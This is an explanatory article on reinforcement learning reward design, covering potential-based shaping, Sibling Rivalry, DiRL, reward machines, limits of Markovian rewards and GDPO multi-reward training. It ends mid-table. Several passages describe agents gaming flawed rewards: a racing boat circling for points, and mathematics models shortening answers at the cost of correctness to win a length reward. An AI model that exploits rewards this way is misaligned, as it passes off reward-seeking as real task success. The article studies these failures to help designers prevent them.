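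Potential-based shaping would have fixed the bicycle's reward but not the boat's. The bicycle had a real goal behind its badly designed bonus, so the designer could rewrite the bonus and keep the goal. In OpenAI's account, the boat's points were the game's own score. Krakovna and colleagues call them a shaping reward, which makes sense if finishing is the true objective, but the agent had no separate reward for finishing. Adding potential-based shaping to the game's score would have preserved the best policy under that score, which could well be to circle in the lagoon. A designer would first have to make finishing the main reward, and could then use the boat's position on the course as a potential.

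*medR* (2026) raises the same problem in medicine, where an agent learns treatment decisions from patient records and the basic reward depends on whether the patient dies. Preserving the best policy under that reward makes sense only if the reward already defines ideal treatment. *medR* therefore uses potentials to help construct the reward rather than to leave an existing one intact.

### When the best policy is safe but hard to find

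The theorem concerns which policy is best, but an agent can still fail to learn that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by directing exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal, and stepping into lava ends the attempt. One of the potentials is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start. Halfway there it is −0.5. If the agent steps into lava at that point, the potential jumps to zero because the attempt has ended, and the agent earns a shaping reward of 0.5. The best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

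Shaping adds the same total reward over the whole attempt whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the reward for the goal itself separates the two outcomes. But an agent that has never reached the goal has never received that reward, and the step that looks best to it may be the one into the lava.

Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state reverses this. The step into lava now costs 0.5, while the step forward still earns about 0.11. Under the theorem the two potentials are equally good, since the best policy is the same. (The shift also takes 1 off the shaping reward for the final step into the goal, so it isn't free of side effects.)

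Rewarding an agent for closeness to the goal can fail even without lava. In a maze, the way to the goal often leads away from it at first, so the agent may settle in a dead end near the goal. A potential based on straight-line distance has the same weakness. A potential based on the number of steps in the shortest open path would avoid this, but the designer needs a map to count those steps.

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studies this trap with a simple reward that is not potential-based. An attempt that ends at the goal earns 1, and any other attempt earns the negative of its final distance from the goal. Reaching the goal still earns the most, so an agent that stays in a dead end has stalled, like the tea robot that only boils water.

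The trap can also arise without walls, as it does in one of their tasks. The agent moves over a 13 × 13 grid of switched-off cells and has to reproduce a target pattern exactly, so the reward requires all 169 cells to be correct. If the target has 30 cells switched on, switching on a random cell is wrong 139 times out of 169. The agent therefore learned early to stop switching cells. A blank grid is a partial solution because it matches every cell that should be off. In a similar task in the building game Minecraft, an agent with a distance reward learned within about 1,000 episodes never to place a block.

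### Two attempts that push each other apart

Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the current policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. If an attempt fails, its reward is

min[0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to where the other attempt ended)]

Suppose one attempt ends in a dead end 2 metres from the goal. A second attempt ends 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the dead end, so its reward is −5 + 4 = −1. If it had ended at the same distance from the goal but 6 metres from the dead end, its reward would have been zero. The plain distance reward would have been −5 in both cases. The new reward is higher for the ending farther from the dead end, which encourages the agent to try other routes.

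The method always trains on the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It trains on the closer one only if that attempt succeeded or the two ended within a chosen distance of each other. Otherwise, the closer attempt probably shows where the policy is about to get stuck, and reinforcing it would make the problem worse. As the policy learns to reach the goal, the reward becomes the plain sparse reward.

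Trott and colleagues compared the methods in two mazes, with five runs each. In one, the agent was a moving point, and in the other it was a simulated walking robot called an ant:

| Method | Runs that found the goal, point maze | Runs that found the goal, ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sparse reward with curiosity bonus | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Hindsight Experience Replay | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
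| Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Hindsight Experience Replay, which replays failed attempts as if the points they reached had been their goals, did well on the 13 × 13 grid, where Sibling Rivalry also learned the task. In the ant maze, even the three runs that found the goal never reached a high success rate. All the goals in this maze were at the far end, so practice at reaching nearby points was of limited use.

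In Minecraft, agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned to build structures of up to 34 blocks and often matched the target exactly. Trott and colleagues did not compare the method in detail with others on this task.

The method's weakness is its sensitivity to the chosen distance. In the point maze, a low setting discarded too many of the closer attempts and slowed progress, while a high setting kept too many and left the agent stuck in the same corridor as under the plain distance reward. The range of settings that work narrows as distance to the goal becomes a more misleading measure of progress. In the longest U-shaped maze, where nearly every point on the right path is farther from the goal than the dead end, success depended on careful tuning. The designer still has to tune this setting, although the method removes the need to find the traps by hand.

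### Checking a reward before training

Several recent systems generate shaping rewards automatically, but not all of them keep the guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that interprets images and text to help build a potential. Mistakes in that potential may slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best, even if the system revises the potential during training.

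A language model writes the rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), and they have no such protection. They can include bonuses that an agent collects at every step, which may give it a reason to prolong the attempt, as in the lagoon. A one-time bonus removes that incentive but can still change which route is best. For example, a racing boat that gets points for the first hit on each target might make long detours to hit them all.

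*PGPO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that carry out tasks over many turns. It estimates potentials from groups of attempts that share a state, then credits each action according to the change in potential at that step. This helps identify useful actions in a long attempt, but the original theorem covers rewards with fixed potentials and doesn't automatically extend to this use.

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) argues that a reward should preserve the best policy, be easy to interpret, and be informative enough to speed up learning. In one of Devidze's methods, an expert who already knows the best policy adapts the reward to what the learner can currently do. This method addresses learning, which the theorem does not cover, but the expert must have solved the task first.

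*CriticHack* (2026) tests rewards for robots that learn from a reward model's judgement of images. One of the errors it tracks is handling the wrong object. Before any training on the reward, the designer runs the policy once, labels the outcomes, and compares the average reward for wrong-object failures with the averages for successes and for all attempts. Policy-gradient training reinforces whatever scores above average, so wrong-object failures may become more common if their average reward is high.

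The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the outcomes by watching the videos. *CriticHack* applied the check in nine studies and made seven of the nine predictions before training. Training with the learned reward led to more wrong-object attempts than training with the true reward in the studies where the check raised a warning, but not in the others.

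This check can find only mistakes that the starting policy already makes often enough to measure. A boat that steers almost at random might never complete a lap of the lagoon, so its first attempts could look harmless. For a game like CoastRunners, a designer could also steer the boat around the lagoon by hand and compare the score with the score for finishing the race.

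## Tasks written as logical formulas

A designer can write the requirements as a logical formula and let software derive the rewards, rather than choosing points and hoping they add up to the right behaviour. For a robot in a building, the formula might be "reach room A or room B, then reach room C, and always avoid the obstacle". An attempt either satisfies this formula or doesn't, so visiting room A a hundred times is worth no more than visiting it once.

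*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) used this task to present DiRL, a method that splits a formula into subtasks, trains a policy for each, and plans a route through them.

### From a formula to a graph

The building has nine rooms in a three-by-three grid. The robot starts at the bottom left. Room A is at the top left, B at the bottom right and C at the top right. The obstacle stands between the start and A, and walls block the direct route from B to C.

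DiRL reads formulas in a language called SpectRL, which has four constructions:

| Construction | When an attempt satisfies it |
|---|---|
| achieve b | Condition b holds at some moment |
| X ensuring b | The attempt satisfies X, and b holds at every moment |
| X ; Y | The attempt satisfies X and afterwards Y |
| X or Y | The attempt satisfies at least one of them |

DiRL turns the formula into a graph of points joined by arrows. Each "achieve" adds a point that represents all the states where its condition holds. A semicolon adds arrows from the end of one task to the beginning of the next, and "or" lets two tasks begin at the same point. "Ensuring" attaches its condition to the arrows and adds no points. The example gives four points (the start, A, B and C) and four arrows (start to A, start to B, A to C, and B to C). An attempt satisfies the formula exactly when it follows arrows from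 the start to C without touching the obstacle.

Each arrow is a small reinforcement learning task. DiRL trains a separate network for each arrow and switches to the next network when the robot reaches the arrow's endpoint.

### Why the easiest first step can be a dead end

The graph shows which routes the formula allows, but not which ones the building allows. Suppose the trained policies succeed at these made-up rates:

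| Route | First leg | Second leg | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Through A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

A learner that chooses the easiest first subgoal goes to B, because the obstacle makes A harder to reach. It then fails to reach C nine times out of ten. The more often it goes to B, the less practice it gets at reaching A, so it may never discover that A is the better choice.

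Under an all-or-nothing reward, this learner has stalled, because going through A would earn almost six times as much. Partial credit can make the same behaviour a partial optimum. If the robot earns w points for reaching either room and 1 more for reaching C, it averages 0.95w + 0.095 points going through B and 0.70w + 0.56 going through A. The route through B is better when w exceeds 1.86.

DiRL compares whole routes instead. It gives each leg a weight equal to minus the logarithm of its success rate, so adding the weights along a route corresponds to multiplying the success rates. The route with the lowest total weight is the most likely to succeed. The route through B has a total of 0.05 + 2.30 = 2.35, and the route through A has a total of 0.36 + 0.22 = 0.58, so the route through A is more likely to succeed.

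To find it, DiRL uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by always continuing from the nearest point it has not yet processed. DiRL first trains the two policies that leave the start. B is nearest, at a distance of 0.05, so DiRL trains the leg from B to C and finds that C is at 2.35 by this route. A is next nearest, at 0.36, so DiRL trains the leg from A to C and finds a shorter route to C, at 0.58, which it keeps.

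This order can also reduce training. If the leg from B to C had succeeded 90% of the time, the path to C through B would have had a cost of 0.16, less than the cost of reaching A. DiRL would have stopped before training any leg out of A, since no route through A can succeed more than 70% of the time.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the chosen route satisfies the formula with a probability of at least e^(−c), where c is the route's cost. Here that lower bound is 0.56. The true probability can be higher, because a robot that strays into B on its way to A and then reaches C also satisfies the formula.

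However, the method does not always find the best route. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights, but the difficulty of a leg depends on where the previous leg ended. DiRL trains each leg from the positions reached by the route most likely to succeed so far. Suppose the task continued from C to a room D, and the robot could reach C through the west door 56% of the time or the east door 50% of the time. If it could then reach D from the west door 30% of the time and from the east door 90% of the time, the east door would be better, at 45% overall compared with 17%. DiRL would make the same greedy mistake within a single room by keeping only the west door.

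### Rooms, blocks and earlier methods

The team compared DiRL with five earlier methods. SpectRL's original algorithm trains a single policy with shaped rewards. TLTL derives a reward from a related logic. QRM and HRM learn from reward machines, described below. R-AVI, like DiRL, plans over regions.

In the nine rooms, most of the earlier methods did reasonably well at reaching A or B when the obstacle was ignored, and at reaching A while avoiding the obstacle. None of them learned the full task with the obstacle, where the right first step is the harder one. Only R-AVI learned an easier version that ignored the obstacle. The methods could therefore handle parts of the formula but not combine them.

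The team lengthened the task in segments, using a building with sixteen rooms. In each segment, the robot had to reach the diagonally opposite room through either of the other two corners. One segment gives a graph with 4 arrows, and four segments give 16. No earlier method got beyond one segment, while DiRL learned all four. The team published the success rates as learning curves, averaged over ten runs, and measured how many steps DiRL needed to reach success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of arrows, which makes sense if each arrow takes about the same amount of practice to learn.

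The results were similar for a simulated robot arm that had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a goal. In the hardest version, the arm also had to choose between two pairs of destinations. DiRL took longer to learn this version but ended up about as successful as on the simpler ones, and the earlier methods were ineffective.

These comparisons favour DiRL in one respect, because it can restart practice from any state it has already seen, which a real robot usually can't do. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the policies trained so far to get the robot into position, which takes extra attempts. If the earlier legs succeed 56% of the time, the robot needs about 1.8 attempts on average for each practice run of the next leg.

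### Scoring a conjunction by its worst term

Within a leg, the robot still needs a reward that shows progress. DiRL gives each condition a score that is positive exactly when the condition holds. For example, "Be within 1 metre of this point" scores 1 minus the distance in metres. DiRL takes the lower of two scores when both conditions must hold, and the higher when either is enough.

If a negative score means that a condition is not met, the minimum of the scores is positive only when every condition holds, whereas the sum can be positive even when one fails. Suppose a gripper scores 0.9 for closeness to a block and −0.2 for the width between its fingers. The minimum is −0.2, but the sum is 0.7, which looks like success although the fingers are in the wrong position.

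The drawback of taking a minimum is that only the lowest score counts, so moving the gripper closer changes nothing until the score for the fingers rises above 0.9. A movement that brings the gripper much closer but slightly worsens the finger width even lowers the overall score. The choice of units matters too. If the designer measures finger width in millimetres and distance in metres, an error of 3 millimetres scores −2 and an error of half a metre scores 0.5, so the overall score depends only on the finger width.

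Scoring a whole attempt this way gives the learner even less information. "Always avoid the obstacle" is scored at the moment the robot came closest to the obstacle, and "eventually reach A" at the moment it came closest to A. The entire score for an attempt of several hundred steps may then depend on a single moment, with no information about the other steps.

A *soft minimum* spreads the learning signal across the terms. It weights each term by e^(−s/τ), where s is the term's score and τ sets how soft the minimum is. With τ at 0.5, 90% of the gripper's learning signal would come from the fingers term and 10% from the closeness term. A larger τ would divide the signal more evenly, but would also let good scores make up for bad ones again.

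TLTL scores entire tasks by their worst term, and it did poorly in the sixteen rooms. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this to its policies having no memory of which rooms they had visited, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the minimum.

DiRL uses the minimum in some places, but for each leg it adds the score for approaching the target to a penalty for breaking the safety condition. A policy might therefore touch the obstacle briefly to arrive sooner. But the search compares routes using each leg's measured rate of *safe* arrivals, so a leg like this lowers a route's ranking and the planner may avoid it.

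### Formulas too coarse to learn from

A formula can be correct and still be hard to learn from. If a room contains a pit near the door, a robot in the pit still satisfies "reach the room", and the policy for the next part of the task has to start from the pit. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a system that looks for such problems and rewrites the formula.

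AutoSpec works on top of a method such as DiRL. When the policy for a leg falls short of a target success rate, AutoSpec studies its attempts and tries several repairs, starting with the smallest. These are the results of tests that isolate individual repairs:

| Repair | Problem | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | Part of the region is a trap | 15% | 85% |
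| Enlarge the region to avoid | The shortest way uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | The leg crosses many rooms | 20% | 90% |
| Restrict the starting region | The goal is out of reach from some starting points | 40% | 80% |

To shrink a target, AutoSpec draws the smallest shape without dents (the convex hull) around the points where successful attempts arrived, and keeps only the part of the target inside it. To add a waypoint, it draws the same kind of shape around the midpoints of successful attempts. If these repairs fail, it looks for a detour through another subgoal. In one task, a detour worked where the direct route never had. Ambadkar and colleagues deliberately set a high required success rate of 99% in the experiments so that every improvement would show.

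The AutoSpec paper proves that any attempt that satisfies the rewritten formula also satisfies the original. AutoSpec can therefore help a stalled learner without accepting attempts that violate the designer's formula. It can't repair an incomplete specification. If the designer forgot to mention an obstacle, a path through it satisfies the original formula. AutoSpec can also discard good solutions, because the reshaped target excludes a corner that no attempt has reached yet, even if a better policy would have used it.

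AutoSpec also needs some successes to learn from. In a building with 100 rooms, it raised DiRL's success rate from near zero to about 60%. It could not improve another method, LSTS, because LSTS spread its practice across all the legs at once and never completed the later ones. In randomly generated versions of the building, DiRL succeeded about 20% of the time alone and 60% with AutoSpec, while average training time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

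### Reward machines

One of the nine-room tasks was to go to the top-left corner and then return to the start. A policy based only on the robot's position can't solve it. Halfway up the left side, the robot should continue upwards if it has not yet visited the corner and head back to the start if it has, but its position is the same in both cases.

A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory. It has a fixed list of stages, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must visit a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. At each step, a *labelling function* lists the facts that are true, such as "at a red object" and "at a triangle". These facts determine whether the machine moves to the next stage. When the agent reaches the blue object in the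 final stage, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops.

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action. The reward for the blue object is not Markovian when the state is just the agent's position, because it depends on what the agent visited earlier. If the state also includes the machine's current stage, the reward becomes Markovian, so ordinary algorithms apply.

Knowing the stage of the task can help a robot even when it could infer the stage from what it sees. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one red block on another from camera images. The arm chooses where to pick or place, and the right choice depends on whether it is already holding a block. The team built the reward machine from demonstrations and gave the arm potential-based rewards for advancing through the stages.

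The potential was 0.7 to the power of the number of stages left, so it was 0.49 with both blocks on the table, 0.7 with one in the gripper, and 1 at the goal. (A potential of 1 at the end works here because it amounts to a reward for finishing.) With a discount factor of 0.7, a correct pick earns 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0. A mistaken attempt to place leaves the blocks where they are and earns 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147. Here are the returns that the networks estimated, next to the correct ones:

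| Situation | Action | Correct | Shaping and stage | Shaping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks on the table | Pick | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| Both blocks on the table | Place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| One block in the gripper | Pick | −0.21 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| One block in the gripper | Place | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

The network without the stage as an input ranked the actions correctly here, but by margins of only 0.017 and 0.038, so a small error is enough to make the arm place when it should pick. The margins were 0.131 and 0.294 for the network with the stage.

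When the blocks changed colour as soon as the arm picked one up, shaping alone worked as well as shaping with stage information. It also worked when the blocks had different sizes. This suggests that the difficulty lay in recognising the stage from the image. In a longer task, where the arm had to put three coloured blocks in their own bins, it learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps with both shaping and stage information. Shaping alone took 10,000 steps, and stage information alone was not enough.

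Camacho and colleagues wrote the detectors for facts such as "holding a block" by hand. In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the agent instead learns its labelling function from a small set of labelled recordings, and can calculate its own rewards for any reward machine that uses those labels. Li and colleagues tested this on an image-based grid and a simulated robot, where the agent learned tasks that methods without this division into reusable labels did not. But these rewards depend on correct labels. If the agent mistakes a flipped brick for a lifted one, the reward machine moves to the next stage as if the brick had been lifted.

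Ambadkar and colleagues describe another system, DeepLTL (2025), as one of several methods that train an agent on many goals so that it can follow new formulas without further training.

### Adding two skills together

When the requirements apply at the same time, a graph of stages doesn't help much. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a separate policy for each requirement and then combined them. Their robot arm had to press a Lego block onto another without hitting an obstacle on the way. The team ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place:

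| Policy | Avoided the obstacle | Stacked the block |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance only | Trained to do so | 0% |
| Stacking only | Never | 30% |
| Combined | Always | 100% |

The avoidance policy brought the block close to its target but never stacked it. This partial solution was by design, because the reward covered avoiding the obstacle and approaching the target but lacked the term needed for pressing the block into place. The stacking policy, which had succeeded in all 20 attempts with no obstacle, hit the obstacle every time. Ten attempts are few, and a policy that succeeds 75% of the time would succeed in all ten about once in every 18 sets of ten. But ten out of ten is too far above 0% and 30% to be luck.

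The team combined the skills by adding their *Q-functions*, which estimate the return from each possible action. An action then scores well if its total estimated return across both tasks is high. The combined policy needed no new practice with the robot.

The sum is only an approximation, because each Q-function assumes that the robot will pursue its own task from the next step onwards. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with one goal at each end, each worth 1 point. Each Q-function gives a value of 1, so the average is 1. But if the robot only has time to reach one goal, the average of its two rewards is 0.5.

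Haarnoja and colleagues prove that this overestimate is limited by how much the two policies disagree. They therefore used *soft Q-learning*, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. In a simulation, they trained one policy to push a cylinder to a vertical line and another to push it to a horizontal line. A varied policy for the vertical line leaves the cylinder at many different heights, so it can be combined with the policy for the horizontal line. A policy that always takes the same action may leave the cylinder at a single height, which could be off the horizontal line. With soft Q-learning, the combined policies pushed the cylinder as close to the point where the lines cross as policies trained directly for that point, or slightly closer.

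The combined task still has an averaged reward, so a large enough reward for stacking can make up for a collision. The obstacle test didn't expose this weakness because the arm could go around the obstacle and stack the block equally well. If the arm could only have stacked the block by touching the obstacle, the result would have depended on the relative size of the two rewards.

### What one reward can express

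Can a single reward always capture several requirements? Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at every step. The left button scores a point on one requirement, and the right button scores a point on the other. The designer wants the policy that maximizes the lower of its two average scores.

Always pressing left gives averages of 1 and 0, and always pressing right gives 0 and 1, so the weaker average is 0 either way. Choosing at random raises the weaker average to 0.5. If a single reward of a points for left and b for right replaces the two scores, the random policy earns (a + b)/2 per step. That can't be more than both a and b, so no choice of a and b ranks the random policy above both of the others.

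Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove the general result. They ask when a single Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several rewards. It can do so only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes four natural rules, apart from special cases:

| Rule for ranking policies | When one reward can still express it |
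|---|---|
| Compare on the most important reward, and use the next one only to break ties | All the rewards are constant, equivalent or exact opposites |
| Compare on the lowest average return | One reward's average is never above any other's, whatever the policy |
| Count how many averages reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies |
| Maximise one average, provided another reaches its threshold | The two rewards are equivalent, no policy gets above the threshold, or every policy reaches it |

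The last rule covers many safety requirements, such as "deliver as fast as possible, with fewer than one collision per thousand trips". A designer can penalize collisions, but no penalty reproduces the rule's ranking of all policies.

The result concerns rankings of policies. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank first, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward will achieve this. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important because training in complex environments rarely reaches the best policy. A reward that only puts the right policy first can still misrank the policies that training does find.

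The theorem doesn't rule out a reward for the robot's formula. If a reward machine tracks the stages and gives a reward of 1 on completion, the average undiscounted return is the probability of satisfying the formula. This single reward is Markovian once the state includes the stage. Memory therefore makes it possible to reward an entire sequence of events, which a reward based on position alone can't do.

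However, the theorem still excludes the four rules when states include a record of the past. For a conjunctive task, the rule based on the lowest average is often the wrong one. Suppose one policy meets only the first of two requirements on half its attempts and only the second on the other half. Its lowest average is 0.5, although it never completes the task. A second policy that meets both requirements on 40% of its attempts and neither on the rest has a lowest average of 0.4. The rule therefore ranks the first policy higher, whereas an all-or-nothing reward for each attempt would rank the second higher.

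When the designer cares about averages, several rewards with separate thresholds can express requirements that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Any single reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. Two rewards with thresholds can separate them, one setting a minimum for how often the agent takes the second action and the other setting a maximum. Miura proves that enough rewards with thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one.

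Skalse and Abate also show that ordinary rewards can't fully express requirements about what *could* happen, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one building, a designer could list the rooms with no way back and penalise entering them. But the list would be wrong for the next building, and drawing it up requires knowledge that the robot was supposed to gain by exploring.

Algorithms already exist for learning several of the excluded rules, and Skalse and Abate suggest training directly on a smooth version of a rule, such as a soft minimum of the average returns. Such an algorithm has to keep the rewards separate during training, because adding them into one number loses information it needs.

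## Short answers that are wrong: several rewards added together

Designers usually train language models on a sum of rewards, such as scores for correctness, length and format. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *GDPO* with models that solve mathematics problems. An answer earned one point for being correct and another for using at most 4,000 *tokens*, which are short pieces of text, often single words. The models soon kept nearly every answer short, but at first they got more answers wrong.

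### How GRPO uses a reward

The models learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt (16 in the mathematics experiments).
2. The reward function scores each output.
3. Each output gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are).
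4. Training raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one. Larger advantages have more effect, up to a limit on how far each token's probability can usefully move in one update.

If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation means that a group with rewards of 0 and 100 has no more influence than one with rewards of 0 and 1. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them, then apply step 3 to the total.

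Liu and colleagues trained three open models in this way on 40,000 competition-level problems. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered, but after about 400 steps it began to fall again and the longest answers grew longer.

### Normalising each reward separately

According to Liu and colleagues, part of the problem is that adding the rewards before normalizing them discards information. Their example has two answers, each scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are again −0.707 and +0.707. The better answer meets only one requirement in the first case and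 both in the second, but GRPO reinforces it equally.

Their method, GDPO, applies step 3 to each reward separately and then adds the advantages. With totals of 0 and 1, the answers differ on only one reward, so the advantages are still −0.707 and +0.707. With totals of 0 and 2, they differ on both, so the advantages double to −1.414 and +1.414. A final step rescales the advantages across all prompts in the batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

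Normalising each reward separately doesn't always distinguish answers with the same total. Liu and colleagues also describe three answers that each total 1, where the first two meet only one requirement and the third meets only the other. With equal weights, GDPO gives the first two an advantage of 0.577 − 0.577 = 0 and the third −1.155 + 1.155 = 0, although Liu and colleagues write that these advantages would be non-zero. GDPO therefore learns nothing from this group either.

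The difference between the methods is easier to see in larger groups. Here are two made-up groups of 16 answers, one from early in training and one from later, with GDPO's advantages before the final rescaling:

| Group | Answer | Number | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Correct but long | 2 | +0.75 | +1.59 |
| Early | Wrong but short | 8 | +0.75 | +0.60 |
| Early | Wrong and long | 6 | −1.25 | −1.33 |
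| Late | Correct and short | 3 | +2.02 | +1.93 |
| Late | Correct but long | 1 | −0.47 | −2.07 |
| Late | Wrong but short | 12 | −0.47 | −0.31 |

GRPO treats a correct long answer and a wrong short one the same, because both have a total reward of 1. GDPO favours the correct answer in the early group, where only two of the 16 answers are correct, but in the late group it penalises the correct long answer much more than the wrong short ones.

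This happens because separate normalisation magnifies rare outcomes. If a fraction p of the group earns a reward, the gap in advantage between earning and missing it is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when p is one half. Early on, correct answers are rare, so GDPO pushes harder for correctness. Once nearly every answer is short, long answers are rare, and GDPO pushes hard against them even when they are correct.

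### Why a lower weight for length changed little

The reward itself also favoured short answers. A correct answer over the limit earned 1, and so did a wrong answer under it. If a model has to exceed the limit to solve a problem, and even then succeeds only some of the time, it earns more on average from a short, wrong answer. The best policy under this reward therefore doesn't try to solve such problems, which makes it a partial optimum.

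An obvious remedy is to multiply the length reward by a weight w below 1. Going over the limit is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. If w is 0.5, for example, the extra tokens must raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tried four weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. They tested it on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students:

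| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed the share of answers over the limit. A weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, although more than 95% of answers still stayed within the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the gap in difficulty. The break-even calculation suggests a similar explanation, since extra tokens probably raise the chance of success by 25 points on more problems than by 50 or 75.

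Under GRPO, the division in step 3 can also cancel the weight completely. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and half of them are short. The short answers then total w and the others total 0, and after the division the advantages are the same for any positive w. So on problems the model never solves, lowering the weight doesn't reduce the push towards short answers relative to other problems. GDPO avoids this because it applies the weights after normalising each reward.

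Accuracy under GRPO rose by about three points as the weight fell. The test has only 30 problems, so this gain is equivalent to answering about one more problem correctly.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues also tried a *conditioned reward*, which gives an answer the point for being short only if it is also correct. A wrong answer now earns 0 however short it is, a correct long answer earns 1, and a correct short answer earns 2.

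Suppose the model can solve a problem 20% of the time within the limit and 50% of the time beyond it. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Staying short | Going over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Length weight of 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Length weight of 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Conditioned, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With the conditioned reward, going over the limit is worthwhile if it more than doubles the chance of a correct answer. This is more likely on hard problems, where the model rarely answers correctly within the limit. The model can still save tokens on problems it solves either way.

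The AIME results for the 7B model fit this calculation. The last column applies the *original* reward to each model, adding the share of correct answers to the share within the limit:

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens | Average original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 1.48 |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 1.53 |
| GRPO, conditioned reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 1.24 |
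| GDPO, conditioned reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 1.45 |

The conditioned reward raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 points under GDPO, but many more answers went over the limit. On the easier MATH benchmark, the share over the limit rose only from 0.5% to 2.7% under GRPO and from 0.1% to 1.4% under GDPO.

For GRPO, the conditioned reward worked less well than lowering the length weight to 0.25. Both gave 53.3% accuracy on AIME, but 29.2% of answers went over the limit with the conditioned reward, compared with 4.9% with the lower weight. The conditioned reward worked better with GDPO, whose model was more accurate than the untrained one and gave much shorter answers.

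The last column helps separate the causes of the lost accuracy. GRPO's model earned less of the original reward than GDPO's ordinary model, so its learning had stalled short of a policy that training could find. The most accurate model also earned less than that model, so a designer who prefers the most accurate one has to change the reward. Averages over all five mathematics benchmarks rank these three models in the same order.

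Once the length reward was conditional, changing its weight had a more predictable effect. Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 under GDPO raised the share of AIME answers over the length limit from 12.3% to 32.8%, but accuracy stayed at 57.7%.

### Correct tool calls in the wrong format

A model can also learn the substance but not the format. In *tool calling*, a language model responds to a request by calling software functions with the right names and parameters. Liu and colleagues trained small models on 4,000 tool-calling examples. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 for putting the reasoning, the calls and the reply in the required structure.

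They compared GRPO and GDPO with a version of GRPO that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. At first sight this version also solves the two-answer problem, since totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and +1. These are the benchmark results for a 1.5B model, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
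|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
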